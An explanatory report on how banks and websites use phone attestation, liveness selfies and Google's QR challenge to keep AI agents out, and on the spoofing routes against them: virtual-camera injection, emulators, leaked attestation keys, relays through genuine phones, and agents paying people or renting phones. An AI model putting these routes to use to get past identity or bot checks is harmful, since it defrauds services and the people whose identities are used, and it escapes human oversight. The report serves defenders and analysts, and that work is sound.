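# Physical-device checks as a barrier to AI agents, and how spoofing weakens them

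## What a physical-device check proves and what it leaves open

A physical-device check is a test that should require real hardware, a real sensor reading or a physical act to pass. Banks use such checks when they open accounts remotely, and some AI companies now use them too. Most began as defences against human fraud, but they now also serve as a barrier to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software such as a browser or a phone. Visual puzzles are an older barrier to automated visitors, but multimodal models (which handle images, video or sound as well as text) increasingly solve them. Google now has a web challenge that requires a phone instead.

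Suppose a customer sends an agent to open a bank account. The agent fills in the name and address, uploads a picture of a driving licence and reaches a page that asks for a live selfie taken with a phone. It can't take one because it has a browser but no phone or face. Banks ask for the selfie because the law requires them to check identity, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"), but such requests have spread beyond banking. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells some users of its models to have a passport, licence or identity card in hand, rules out photocopies and screenshots, and warns that they may also need to take a live selfie with a phone. Anthropic earlier accepted a computer's webcam as well. Phones do have an advantage, because a phone app can usually check more about its device than a web page can, according to Haider's *Your liveness check passed. Was there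 ever a camera?*, a vendor's guide for small banks.

Agents already take part in account opening. BioCatch, a fraud-detection firm, reports that nearly half of the agent interactions it detected in its customers' sessions came at this stage, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity takes shape across fraud detection and access controls*. This is a vendor's count, and it leaves out any agents BioCatch failed to detect. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an organisation that lets such an agent in without registering it does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far that authority goes, or whether today's agent is the one the customer set up.

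### Five claims in one selfie

When the selfie passes, the bank concludes that its customer is there and wants an account. That conclusion rests on five separate claims:

1. Device: the phone is genuine and runs the software it appears to run.
2. Camera: the picture came from that phone's camera, just now.
3. Liveness: the picture shows a living person and not a copy of one.
4. Identity: the person is who they say they are.
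5. Approval: the person agrees to this particular action.

Device attestation supports the device claim with a signed statement about what a device is and what software it runs, rooted in a key held in the hardware. The server sends a nonce, a fresh random value that prevents reuse of old answers, and the phone returns a signed reply. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the parties: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party (here the bank) acts on the result. It also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice. The bank still has to decide whether to trust the phone, with attestation informing that decision.

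The signature covers a fairly narrow set of facts. According to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, if the chain of certificates leads back to Google's root key and Google has revoked none of them, the app's key is in hardware that Google believes to be secure and has the properties listed in the certificate. Attestation can also report the state in which the phone booted. A second service, described in Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, helps a server judge whether a request comes from the genuine app on a certified device, but neither service reports anything about a photograph.

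So the device claim can be true even when the camera claim is false. In *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), an Apple trust and safety engineer explains that a compromised device could still pass attestation and act as a "broker", producing valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. The bank then receives a valid signature from a real iPhone and a picture from somewhere else. This is a relay, in which someone passes the challenge to a genuine device or person elsewhere and returns the answer. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* described an earlier version of the problem, involving the security chips in ordinary computers, and named it the cuckoo attack. A chip can attest to the software on its own machine, but the user had no standard way to tell which machine the chip was in, and Parno found none of the available remedies fully satisfying.

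Even if the camera is real and the picture was just taken, someone may have pointed the phone at a printed photograph, a second screen or a mask. This is called a presentation attack, and liveness checks, which test whether a living person is present at the moment of capture, exist largely to catch it. ISO/IEC (2023), the international framework standard for detecting these attacks, lists the signs these checks can use: anatomy (skin and blood absorb light in characteristic ways), involuntary reactions such as the pulse or the iris's response to light, and voluntary reactions such as turning the head on request.

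Even if the applicant is a living person, they may not be who they claim to be. The simplest case is a thief who holds up somebody else's licence. The bank then relies on software that compares the selfie with the licence photograph. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that such software wrongly match at most 1 comparison in 10,000. That is a strong defence against a random stranger but presumably a weaker one against the licence holder's sister, which is why the guidelines call for human examiners to train on images of relatives and twins. The comparison can't detect a forged licence that carries the applicant's own photograph, because the face matches and only the name is invented. The bank has to catch that forgery by examining the document or checking the name against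 official records.

Approval is the hardest claim to establish with a camera. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* describes an attacker who persuades a legitimate applicant to complete the identity check under false pretences, such as by posing as an employer. The phone, picture, face and name are all genuine, but the person does not know what account they have opened. ISO/IEC acknowledge this limit in a note to their definition of presentation attack detection, which "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent".

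Agents widen this gap because the person no longer carries out each act herself. An International Monetary Fund paper argues that identity checks and multifactor logins assume a human explicitly approves each transaction, according to a summary in Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity*. A customer who shows her face on Monday so that an agent can open a savings account has not agreed to a loan on Tuesday. Vendors have started to sell products meant to close the gap, though the available descriptions are their own. Sumsub's product can require a liveness test when an agent opens an account, changes who controls it or makes a large payout, according to Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026). Incode's product requires a face check from the person behind the agent, then compares every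 later action with the instructions and time limits that the person set, as Biometric Update's *Incode extends fraud protection to AI agents with biometric liveness* reports. In Incode's design, the evidence of approval is the record of those instructions and limits, and the face check only links a person to that record.

Conversely, the early claims can be unproven while the later ones are true. Phones that launched with an Android version older than 7.0 generally cannot produce hardware attestation, but their owners may be alive, correctly named and willing. A service that requires proof of all five claims will turn some of these people away. Tests of liveness checks therefore often report two error rates. APCER is the share of attacks of a given type that a check wrongly accepts. For example, if a laboratory presents 200 printed photographs and 6 get through, the APCER for that type of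 attack is 3%. BPCER is the share of genuine attempts that the check wrongly rejects. A designer can usually lower either rate by letting the other rise, so one figure is of little use without the other.

### From the scene to the server

A camera lens focuses light from whatever is in front of it, whether that is a face or a picture of a face. Presentation attacks take place at this stage, in the scene. The sensor then turns the light into numbers. Someone with tools and patience could modify or replace the sensor. ISO/IEC mention this possibility but exclude it from their series of standards, which assumes that the sensor works properly and also leaves out the connection between the capture equipment and the rest of the system.

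Once the sensor has captured a picture, software can replace that data with other data. The operating system passes the frames to whichever app has requested the camera. At this step, an attacker can use a virtual camera, which is software that an app accepts as a camera but that delivers any video its operator chooses. An attacker can also do without a phone by using an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone, including its camera sensor, on another computer. A rooted device (or "jailbroken", for an iPhone) is a real phone whose owner has removed the operating system's restrictions. On such a phone, an attacker can alter the app while it runs so that it replaces real frames with false ones.

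The app then sends the picture over the network. Encryption protects it from strangers along the way but helps little when the attacker is the sender. The protected channels that Temoshok and colleagues require let the phone confirm that it has reached the right server, but unless a service adds something more, the server cannot confirm what is sending the picture. Haider lists one attack that skips the app, in which the fraudster sends doctored images directly to the verification company's servers. Breaking into the server that does the comparing would be an ordinary computer intrusion, which NIST leaves to ordinary computer security.

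An injection attack is any input that enters after the lens and replaces the camera's data before the service analyses it. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) also distinguishes attacks that go through the physical camera from those that bypass it, and treats the search for virtual cameras as a separate layer of defence that does not depend on how the video looks. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* separates the defences by what they protect, with liveness checks protecting the camera, deepfake detection the image, and injection detection the pipeline.

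Buyers of these systems do confuse resistance to masks and photographs with resistance to injected video. Haider imagines a small credit union whose new member uploads a licence, turns their head when asked and passes the liveness check, although no face was ever in front of a phone. Haider works for a company that sells verification, but it is still true that success against masks and photographs is no evidence of success against injected video, or the reverse. Requirements in the NIST guidelines reflect a similar position. Temoshok and colleagues find that every kind of remote identity proofing is in some way vulnerable to injection and forged media, and that a face comparison does nothing to prevent it. Liveness checks give partial protection, since injected video still has to look alive, but the guidelines also require technical controls that raise confidence in a genuine sensor, such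 as looking for a virtual camera, an emulator or a jailbroken phone. They only recommend device attestation or authentication of the sensor itself, so a service can meet every requirement and still have no signed evidence for the device claim.

### Four opponents

How much any of this matters depends on who is trying to get through. Four opponents are worth keeping apart.

A software-only agent has a computer, a browser and whatever programs it can run, which may include an emulator and a model that generates video. It cannot hold a mask up to a camera, but in principle it can insert generated video into the data stream after the camera's sensor. The main thing it lacks is a signing key inside a real phone.

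An agent that can spend money may be able to get past a physical-device check by renting time on a phone in another city or paying a stranger to appear on camera for ten minutes. The IMF paper is already about agents that can execute payments, so this threat is more than hypothetical. Against such agents, the check mainly makes access more expensive.

An agent helped by a willing person can use a real phone and a real face, so it doesn't have to spoof either. Often that person is the customer, who wants the account but would rather not fill in the form. The device, camera, liveness and identity claims are then all true, but they don't show whether the person approved what the agent does next. The helper may also be an accomplice who opens accounts for someone else to use, and the selfie looks the same either way.

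A human fraudster with AI tools has hands, phones, money and often some practice, and uses a model for particular tasks, such as faking a face or a document.

Most of the published evidence concerns human fraudsters. A report by the research firm Liminal and the identity company Unico, summarised in Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification*, attributes 30.9% of fraud cases to physical presentation attacks, 45.8% to simple injection and 23.3% to advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors. Those figures sort cases by technique and don't show whether a person or an AI agent carried them out. Researchers at the security company Check Point observed AI become an active participant in cyber operations over the past year, according to Business Standard's *How generative AI is weakening digital trust in financial services sector*, but their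 account of identity fraud still mostly describes criminals who use models to fabricate people. NIST does not treat AI as a separate type of threat; its controls address known attacks that people may carry out or scale up with AI tools.

Whether such evidence applies to agents depends on what the human contributed. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) used 108 live sessions, some genuine and some with a real-time face swap, to evaluate a liveness check that asks for random gestures. In a face swap, a person makes the requested gesture and software replaces the face. The results are therefore direct evidence about whether a check can recognise face-swapped video, but much weaker evidence about an agent with only software, which would have to generate the right movement in time without a performer. Where the human did everything at a keyboard, however, it would be unwise to assume that an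 agent cannot do the same.

Evidence from human fraud can also understate the danger from agents, because an agent can keep trying. NIST's ceiling for accepted impostor attacks in remote face checks is just under 7 in 100. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts are not independent, since a fake that fails once will probably fail again, and services can limit retries. But a program can keep working through a list of stolen identities long after a person would tire.

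## How a phone proves that it is genuine, and how the proof is faked

A bank's server receives only data from a phone, and a program on any computer can send the same model name, software version and screen size that a real phone would. Device attestation adds a signature that a program can't make up. The server can check the signature without having the secret key in the phone's hardware, because Google and Apple publish the public keys that the check starts from.

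Android's version, key attestation, is easier to follow because Google publishes the format of the evidence and any server can examine it.

### Key attestation step by step

The first evidence that a phone is genuine comes from checks it runs when the owner switches it on. Code that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip checks the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader then checks Android. A-SIT Plus' *Android Attestation Deep Dive*, a guide from a company that makes software for checking attestations, lists four possible boot states: verified, self-signed, unverified and failed. The phone also records whether the bootloader is locked. A locked bootloader normally loads only operating systems that the manufacturer has signed.

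These results go to secure hardware, a part of the phone that Android can use but can't look inside. On most phones this is a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the main processor with its own small operating system. Some phones also have a secure element, which is a separate, tamper-resistant chip. When the customer reaches a page that requires a genuine phone, the following happens:

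1. The server sends the bank's app a nonce.
2. The app passes the nonce to the secure hardware and asks for a new pair of keys. The private key stays inside the hardware.
3. The hardware writes a certificate for the new public key. This contains the nonce, the boot state, the lock state, the dates of the phone's security updates, the name of the app that made the request and a fingerprint of the key with which the developer signs that app. The hardware signs the certificate with its attestation key, a separate key that it keeps for this purpose.
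4. The app sends the server this certificate and the ones above it in the chain. Each carries a signature made with the key of the next one up, and the top one is Google's root.
5. The server checks the signatures against its own copy of Google's root and looks for each certificate on Google's revocation list. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, requires a verified boot state and a locked bootloader, matches the app's name and fingerprint to the bank's real app, and confirms that hardware holds the key.

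The fingerprint matters because anyone can build an app with the bank's name, but only the bank can sign it with the bank's key. Google tells developers to run the checks on a separate server, because a compromised phone could fake a passing result. It also warns them to trust only the attestation statement nearest the root. An attacker may add their own certificates to a genuine chain, and the statements in those certificates did not come from secure hardware.

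Some facts in the certificate are more reliable than others. The boot state comes from code that runs before Android starts, but the app's name and fingerprint come from Android itself, which looks them up at the time of the request. Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026), a white paper on digital identity documents, says the link between key and app is "only as secure as the operating system itself". An attacker who took over Android after a clean start could therefore, in principle, obtain a genuine certificate with a true boot state and a false app name.

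The check also reveals little about what happens afterward. Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* that the phone companies' services measure an app at or near the time it loads and don't check it while it runs. If malicious code enters the app later, the earlier result doesn't change. Their prototype uses a recent feature of ARM processors to put a protected monitor inside the app's own memory. Compared with a monitor in a separate process, it cut the overhead of the checks roughly tenfold in one use and fiftyfold in another. Its security still depends on the attested operating system being sound.

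### Google's verdicts and Apple's attested keys

A bank that uses key attestation reads the phone's certificates itself, which makes it the verifier in the vocabulary of Birkholz and colleagues. With the Play Integrity API, Google is the verifier and the bank receives a verdict, so the bank's developers don't have to read certificates. The verdict covers the app (whether it matches the version on Google Play), the account (whether this user got the app there) and the device. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines four labels for the device, most of which mean different things on old and new phones.

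| Label | Android 13 and later | Android 12 and earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | An attestation key that leads to Google; the bootloader may be unlocked and the system modified | Basic system checks |
| Device | A certified phone, with hardware-backed proof of a locked bootloader and a manufacturer's system | A certified phone, with hardware evidence playing only a partial role |
| Strong | The device label, plus security updates within the last year | Hardware-backed proof of boot integrity, with no rule about updates |
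| Virtual | An emulator with Google Play services that passes Google's checks, for apps released to Google Play Games on PCs | The same |

Google tightened the requirements in the middle column in May 2025, when it began to require hardware-backed evidence for all the phone labels on Android 13 and later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimated that this would reduce device-label responses by about 0.4%. The new rule about updates had a larger estimated effect, a 14.5% drop in strong responses.

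Play Integrity tells the bank which label a phone earned but not how it earned it, so the bank has to trust Google's judgment. BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* sets out how Germany's interior ministry would spot unsafe phones for a state identity wallet. It says that it is uncertain how far these verdicts can be trusted, because it is unclear how Google's servers evaluate the evidence. It also notes that people who root their phones often target the service with leaked keys. When the hardware evidence is unavailable, Google can use other, unspecified signals to give a phone a temporary verdict.

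Apple's App Attest is closer to key attestation in form. The app asks the Secure Enclave, Apple's isolated security processor, to create a key, and Apple certifies it. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server then checks the certificates against Apple's root and confirms that the nonce is its own and that the key belongs to its app. Other fields give the app's version and how it was distributed, for example through the App Store or as a test build. The phone then signs each important request with the same key, producing what Apple calls an assertion. A counter must rise with every assertion, so an old one cannot be reused.

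Apple lists no field for an iPhone's boot state or security updates, though for Macs it lists a value that corresponds to full security settings. The server therefore relies on the iPhone to refuse improper requests, which works if the iPhone is unmodified. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* states that a compromised copy of an app on an unmodified device can't create valid assertions, but an attacker who modifies the operating system might get around this restriction. Apple considers that difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud. Android's boot fields help somewhat because they reveal a phone that starts with a modified system, but they don't reveal one that an attacker takes over later.

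Excluding rooted phones also removes one convenient place to falsify the camera picture. But passing either company's check doesn't identify who is operating the phone. An AI agent could tap through the bank's real app on a genuine, locked, fully updated phone, and the phone would pass every check described so far.

Google offers developers an opt-in signal, called app access risk, that shows whether other apps on the phone have permission to view the screen or control input. This should expose many agents that run as an app on the phone. The signal excludes accessibility services that Google has verified, because disabled customers need them.

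A phone's secure hardware can also hold a key that it will use to sign only after a fingerprint or PIN check, and the key's certificate shows whether it has that restriction. Google presents explicit human confirmation as a way to stop software agents from silently acting for a user. A fingerprint is the stronger check because the sensor sends its reading straight to the isolated environment, and Android only carries the signed result. A PIN passes through ordinary Android, where malware can record it and enter it again. Still, a fingerprint match shows only that someone whose fingerprint is enrolled on the phone touched the sensor.

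Few Android apps require the user to authenticate or approve a message before they use a key. In *KeyDroid*, Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2025) examined the code of nearly half a million free Android apps, each with at least 10,000 downloads. About 16% of the keys that these apps stored in Android's key store required any user authentication, and under 3% required a fingerprint or other biometric. Android can also ask the user to approve a particular message, and it then signs a record of the approval. Blessing and colleagues could read the setting for this feature in 26 places where app code mentioned it, and only two turned it on.

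### Why an emulator fails, and where it still works

Suppose that an agent has no phone and runs the bank's app in an emulator in a data centre. The emulator can receive the nonce, create a pair of keys, and even write a certificate that describes a locked phone with last week's updates. But it can't sign that certificate with an attestation key whose own certificate leads to Google's root, because Google has never certified such a key for it. A better multimodal model doesn't help, because skill at reading screens or imitating faces doesn't give the agent a certified private key.

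The emulator can produce the same kind of certificate, because Android includes a software version of attestation for phones without suitable hardware. This version signs the certificate with a key in Android's source code. Google notes that the key is not secret, so an attacker pretending to have secure hardware could have made the certificate. A server will accept it if the server checks only that the signatures agree with each other and doesn't compare the top certificate with Google's root.

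More often, the service never requests the proof. Blessing and colleagues found 2,724 requests for key attestation in their apps, which they equate to 0.98% of keys. They call this a significant increase on a January 2021 scan, in which Imran and colleagues found only 5 of 112,886 apps using attestation. An increase is plausible, but its size is hard to judge because one figure counts keys and the other counts apps. Blessing and colleagues' paper, *KeyDroid*, also describes the 2021 sample as random in one passage and as apps from sensitive categories, such as finance and medicine, in another.

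The 0.98% figure suggests that very few developers examine the hardware evidence directly. It is poor evidence of how widely Play Integrity is used, because an app that uses Google's verdict does not have to request key attestation itself. Many of the attestation requests may not reflect a developer's decision, because about 95% of the calls that set up keys came from third-party code libraries.

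Services also have legitimate reasons to accept weaker signals. When a phone has no secure hardware, Android's key store falls back to software without an error, so that apps keep working on cheap and old models. A bank that wants customers with old phones has to accept weaker signals from them, and software can then try to pass as an old phone. Play Integrity can report the phone's Android version, but Google describes that field as most reliable on Android 13 and later, and the bank mainly needs it for older versions.

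In the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google presents the device verdict as a way to detect "risky devices and emulated environments". An emulator that fails Google's checks gets no device label, but the service still has to act on that result. Google suggests requiring extra steps from less trusted devices before a sensitive action, and Apple likewise advises developers to assess the risk before they block anyone. This is sensible when a customer's phone has a fault. But if the extra step is a selfie, someone using an emulator that failed the device check might still get through with generated video.

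### Leaked factory keys

An agent's operator who obtained a genuine attestation key could use it to sign an emulator's attestations, and the signatures would be valid. Until recently, such keys could leak at quite a few points. Google sent secret attestation keys to phone manufacturers, who installed them in phones on the production line. According to Google, each key went into at least 100,000 phones so that websites and apps could not use it to track an individual owner.

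Most manufacturers seem to have handled this safely. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many stored the key as an encrypted file that only the intended phone's hardware could open, so a copy was useless. Keys leak when a manufacturer or supplier uses an unencrypted format, meant for development, outside controlled testing. Google forbids that format on production phones, but fully automatic tests for it aren't practical, and compliance depends partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits.

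Someone who copies an unencrypted key can use it on other devices to produce attestations that appear authentic. Their signatures pass verification, so the server's only defence is the revocation list. Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, monitoring social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from researchers. It typically revokes them within several days. A server that doesn't check the list will keep accepting a leaked key after Google revokes it.

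Revoking a stolen key makes the 100,000 or more honest owners who share it fail the check along with the thief. Google considers the scale of the impact when deciding when to revoke a key, and usually waits if it can securely give the affected phones new keys. Sharing keys probably also makes a theft harder to detect. A bank that sees one attestation key behind hundreds of accounts can't conclude much, since that many phones are supposed to share the key.

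A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys are a poor tool for mass fraud. A criminal who spread a doctored banking app to thousands of victims, for example, would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and extra equipment to route requests through them, and phishing is cheaper. According to community reports, which A-SIT Plus treats as anecdotal, a traded key lasts from days to a couple of weeks, and many of the keys on sale no longer work.

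The argument applies only partly to agents. A-SIT Plus also says that leaked keys matter most where the attacker controls the device and can manage reuse carefully. Anyone who runs an agent in an emulator controls that device completely and has no victims' phones to manage. They still need fresh keys, though, and heavy use makes a key easier to detect. A leaked key therefore seems well suited to opening a modest number of valuable accounts, but not to running thousands of agents for months.

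### New keys, a new root and old phones

Google uses remote key provisioning to avoid sending secrets to factories. Each phone has its own secret, and the manufacturer registers only the matching public key with Google (or supplies certificates that link it to a known manufacturer). The phone's secure hardware later creates attestation keys and signs a request for certificates. Android passes the request to Google's server, which checks the signature and returns certificates that currently last about two weeks. The phone keeps a small stock of these keys and assigns a different one to each app, which protects privacy without sharing keys between phones.

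With the new method, a thief has no batch key to copy from a factory file, and a key that leaked would soon lack a valid certificate. Google can also revoke a key without affecting other users, or stop issuing certificates to one suspicious phone. According to Google, leaks of attestation keys affect only the older method. Support for the new method was optional under the Android 15 policy, and phones that launch with Android 16 support only the new method.

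This led to the change of root in 2026. Google created a new root key that uses ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and plans to add one designed to withstand quantum computers. Phones with remote provisioning began to receive certificates under the new root in February 2026 and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for Android device administrators, confirms that the switch has happened. A server that holds only the old root now rejects most modern Android phones.

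Phones with factory keys can't replace them, so they will stay on the old root indefinitely instead of moving to the new one. A bank that wants to serve their owners has to keep trusting the old root, so a key leaked from any of those batches will still work at that bank until Google revokes it.

A server can now use the root of a phone's certificate chain to tell whether the phone has short-lived keys, which the new root indicates, or a factory key, which the old root indicates. A bank could accept either root for checking a balance but require the new one for opening an account. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable to require remote provisioning where the stakes are high, but warns against treating every older phone as suspect, since many have keys that nobody can practically reuse elsewhere. A strict rule would mostly turn away honest people who haven't bought a phone recently.

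### Flaws in the trusted software

Attestation also depends on the software inside the secure hardware, because that software writes the certificate. An attacker who exploits a bug in it may be able to extract a key or get a false statement signed, and the certificate chain will still lead to Google's root. Blessing and colleagues cite earlier research that found design flaws in several versions of ARM TrustZone, the technology behind most phones' trusted execution environments. Those flaws left even data in the protected area potentially vulnerable to sophisticated attackers.

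It is unclear how often anyone uses such a flaw to pass an attestation check, but Google has at least planned for the possibility. Its revocation list includes "software flaw" as a standard reason, alongside key compromise, and its example of the list's format includes a key suspended because of a bug in the key store.

Researchers have also begun to look for faults on phones in everyday use. *DROIDCCT* (2026) describes a test that ran for at most a second on a small, random share of connected Android phones and reported problems to the manufacturers. It could examine only rough timings and what the key store outputs, such as public keys, signatures and encrypted data, so it would miss any bug that doesn't affect these.

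A separate secure element is harder to attack because it has its own processor and memory and shares little with Android. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of Android devices had some form of secure element in 2023, compared with 96% of iPhones. They also found that only about 4.6% of apps requested it for any key. Speed may be a reason, since someone opening a bank account, for example, would have to wait while the phone created the key. On a Pixel 8, creating a common type of key pair (RSA-2048) took 9.2 seconds in the secure element, 1.9 seconds in the trusted execution environment and 0.2 seconds in ordinary software.

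The usual remedy is an update, which a server can enforce by checking the dates in the certificate or requiring Play Integrity's strong label. The 14.5% drop that Google expected roughly indicates how many phones such a rule affects. Remote provisioning helps less here than with leaked keys because the phone is genuine, so Google will keep renewing its certificates until it has a reason to stop. This failure also depends more on skill at finding bugs than on obtaining a stolen key, so this part of attestation would suffer most if attackers became better at analysing software.

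### A genuine phone that answers for another device

Even with perfect hardware and no leaks, an attacker can sometimes use a phone's key. Secure hardware stops the attacker from copying the key out of the phone, but Blessing and colleagues note that someone with full control of Android can still make the hardware use the key where it is. An emulator elsewhere can then pass the bank's nonce to that phone and return the phone's signed reply. A nonce doesn't prevent this kind of relay, because the relayed reply is new and that is all a nonce proves.

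This is the phone version of the cuckoo attack, which Parno described in July 2008 for computers' security chips. If malware on a laptop forwarded every question for the chip to the attacker's own machine, the owner would get correct answers and conclude that her laptop was safe. Parno traced the error to one assumption in his formal model, that a chip is in a computer whenever the computer reports that it is.

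Measuring the delay could not reliably reveal that a question had been forwarded, because the chips of the time were far too slow and their timing varied too much for the extra travel time to stand out. They took half a second or more to compute a signature, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. Cutting the laptop's network connection also fails if the attacker has extracted the key from their own chip and given a copy to the malware.

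Parno's more promising suggestions included a special socket wired directly to the chip, and a barcode on the computer's case that the owner could photograph to learn which chip should be inside. Both rely on an honest person at the machine. A bank can't assume that the person holding the phone is honest, because that person may have set up the relay and could photograph whichever barcode the bank expects.

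*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) recounts how later researchers split the task into two checks. *Existence checking* establishes that genuine hardware produced the answer, and *residence checking* establishes that this hardware is in the particular device being checked. Phone attestation handles existence well, but designers still have to address residence deliberately. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposed protocol for attesting apps, separately requires that evidence come from the intended machine, and its attack model includes a malicious app that relays the request to a legitimate one.

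Phone makers mainly respond by making the relay easy to notice. In the Apple forum thread *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a developer named Lou asked whether a second device that received an attestation from the "broker" device Apple had warned of could then sign requests by itself. An Apple engineer confirmed that it could not, because the private key stays in the phone that made it. The relay phone therefore has to remain available and sign every request that needs an assertion.

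Each new client also tends to add to a count that Apple shares with developers: the approximate number of attested keys an app has created on a given device over the past 30 days. A high count may mean that one phone is serving many clients, but Apple warns that it also rises for innocent reasons, such as reinstalling the app, restoring a backup or giving the phone to someone else. A phone that serves two or three clients would be hard to tell from one whose owner often reinstalls the app. The count limits how much an attacker can do with one phone, and Apple's engineer describes it as a secondary signal.

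Google has a comparable signal, which counts an app's recent requests on each device by the hour. Its labels also help. Google says it can't guarantee that a phone with only the basic label isn't a proxy for a virtual copy of Android. The device label requires a locked bootloader and a manufacturer's system, so an attacker has to compromise the phone without changing either, which is considerably harder than unlocking the bootloader.

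Attackers can also use unmodified phones. An operator who owns enough of them can run the bank's genuine app on each one and control them remotely, and every field of the attestation will be accurate.

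## Web challenges that ask for a real device instead of a puzzle

An app can get signed evidence from the phone it runs on, but a web page generally can't get the same from a laptop. Websites have relied instead on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as selecting every square of a photograph that contains a traffic light. Bots now solve these faster and more reliably than people, according to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026).

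Google runs the best-known CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, and its new alternative uses the visitor's phone. The website shows a QR code on the computer, the visitor scans it, and the phone supplies evidence that the computer can't. Google announced the challenge in October 2025 and launched it on 22 April 2026 as part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA.

The announcement *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025) gives an example of the problem. A shop releases a popular product, and 10,000 customers each send an AI agent to buy one. On another day, a single scalper sends 10,000 agents to buy the entire stock. The shop wants to serve the customers' agents and stop the scalper's, but an ordinary security system can't distinguish between them.

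Google's case for the QR code is economic. Zhen and Hamilton want challenges that are "economically unviable for AI to solve at scale", and argue that software can't affordably fake a unique person using a unique piece of hardware. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) makes the same argument. Neither post calls faking impossible or gives a price or an error rate. The October post also describes the scan as high-assurance evidence that a unique human is present, a much stronger claim that the steps of the challenge don't support.

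### From a flagged visit to a verdict

Google intends most visitors never to see the code. Fraud Defense assesses visits in the background, and site owners can also write rules that trigger a challenge. To complete the QR challenge, the visitor scans the code with a phone, according to Google Cloud's *Select challenge types*. On Android, the necessary software is part of Google Play services, which comes with most Android phones. The visitor presses one button to confirm and another to finish. On an iPhone, the scan can open an App Clip, a small part of an app that runs without installation. Visitors already browsing on a phone get a button instead of the code.

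The phone runs the verification in its trusted execution environment. The website then gets a response token, which its server sends to Google for assessment. Google returns risk scores and reason codes, according to InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA*, and the site decides what to do with them.

Google's documentation doesn't explain what the phone signs, or which phones fail apart from those with old software, so outsiders have had to infer this. Kushnir (2026), who sells a competing CAPTCHA, concludes in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged* that an Android phone must receive Play Integrity's device label.

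There is some evidence against that inference. GrapheneOS is a security-focused version of Android that comes without Google's software, though users can install Google Play in a restricted form. Its developers complain that Play Integrity bans their system, but their *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* reports that the QR challenge currently works on it. This is probably accurate, because they know their own system and the report weakens their complaint. If so, Google was not requiring the device label in the spring of 2026. It may have been accepting the basic label, which a phone with a modified system can earn, or using some other check. Google could tighten the requirement later without changing anything the visitor sees.

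### What a scan leaves open

A successful scan is fairly good evidence that a phone took part, but weak evidence that a person did. Something has to aim the phone's camera at the code and press the buttons, but Google mentions no fingerprint, face check or PIN at any step. Kushnir expects bot operators to point phones that cost about $30 each at a screen and automate the rest. When the challenge appears on the phone itself, there is no code to scan.

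The phone also doesn't have to be near the browser. The QR code is a picture of a web address, so anyone can copy it and send it elsewhere. A commenter in the forum thread *Google broke reCAPTCHA for de-googled Android users* suggests that the owner of one website could display a code taken from another. Visitors who thought they were verifying themselves to the first site would then be passing a challenge for a bot at the second. The commenter doesn't report having tried this relay. Google may have defences, such as comparing the two devices' network addresses, but its description of the challenge doesn't mention any test of whether the devices are together.

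Sometimes the person with the phone is openly helping the agent, as when a customer scans the code so that her shopping agent can carry on. Zhen says the purpose of the challenge is to involve a human when an agent's behaviour looks suspicious. That suits the shop with 10,000 honest customers. But the customer has confirmed only a "verification", and the documented steps don't include telling her what the agent will do next, so the scan is poor evidence that she approved a particular purchase.

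Whether the scalper's 10,000 agents become too expensive depends on how often Google lets one phone pass. Suppose each agent faces one challenge a day and a phone can complete one scan a minute. Without a limit, a phone could clear 1,440 challenges a day, so seven phones would cover all the agents. With a limit of ten a day, the scalper would need 1,000 phones. Google doesn't publish a limit, though the phrase "unique piece of hardware" suggests that it counts how often each phone is used. GrapheneOS opposes the whole approach, but its account gives some support to the claim that device checks make it expensive to run many agents. It says that people can spoof Play Integrity's device label, but that Google detects the spoofing quite well and blocks it once it happens at scale.

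### The puzzles behind the buttons

On its support page in late July 2026, Google still described the QR code as an experimental challenge in Preview. Visitors unable to complete it could press a button to get a visual or audio puzzle instead.

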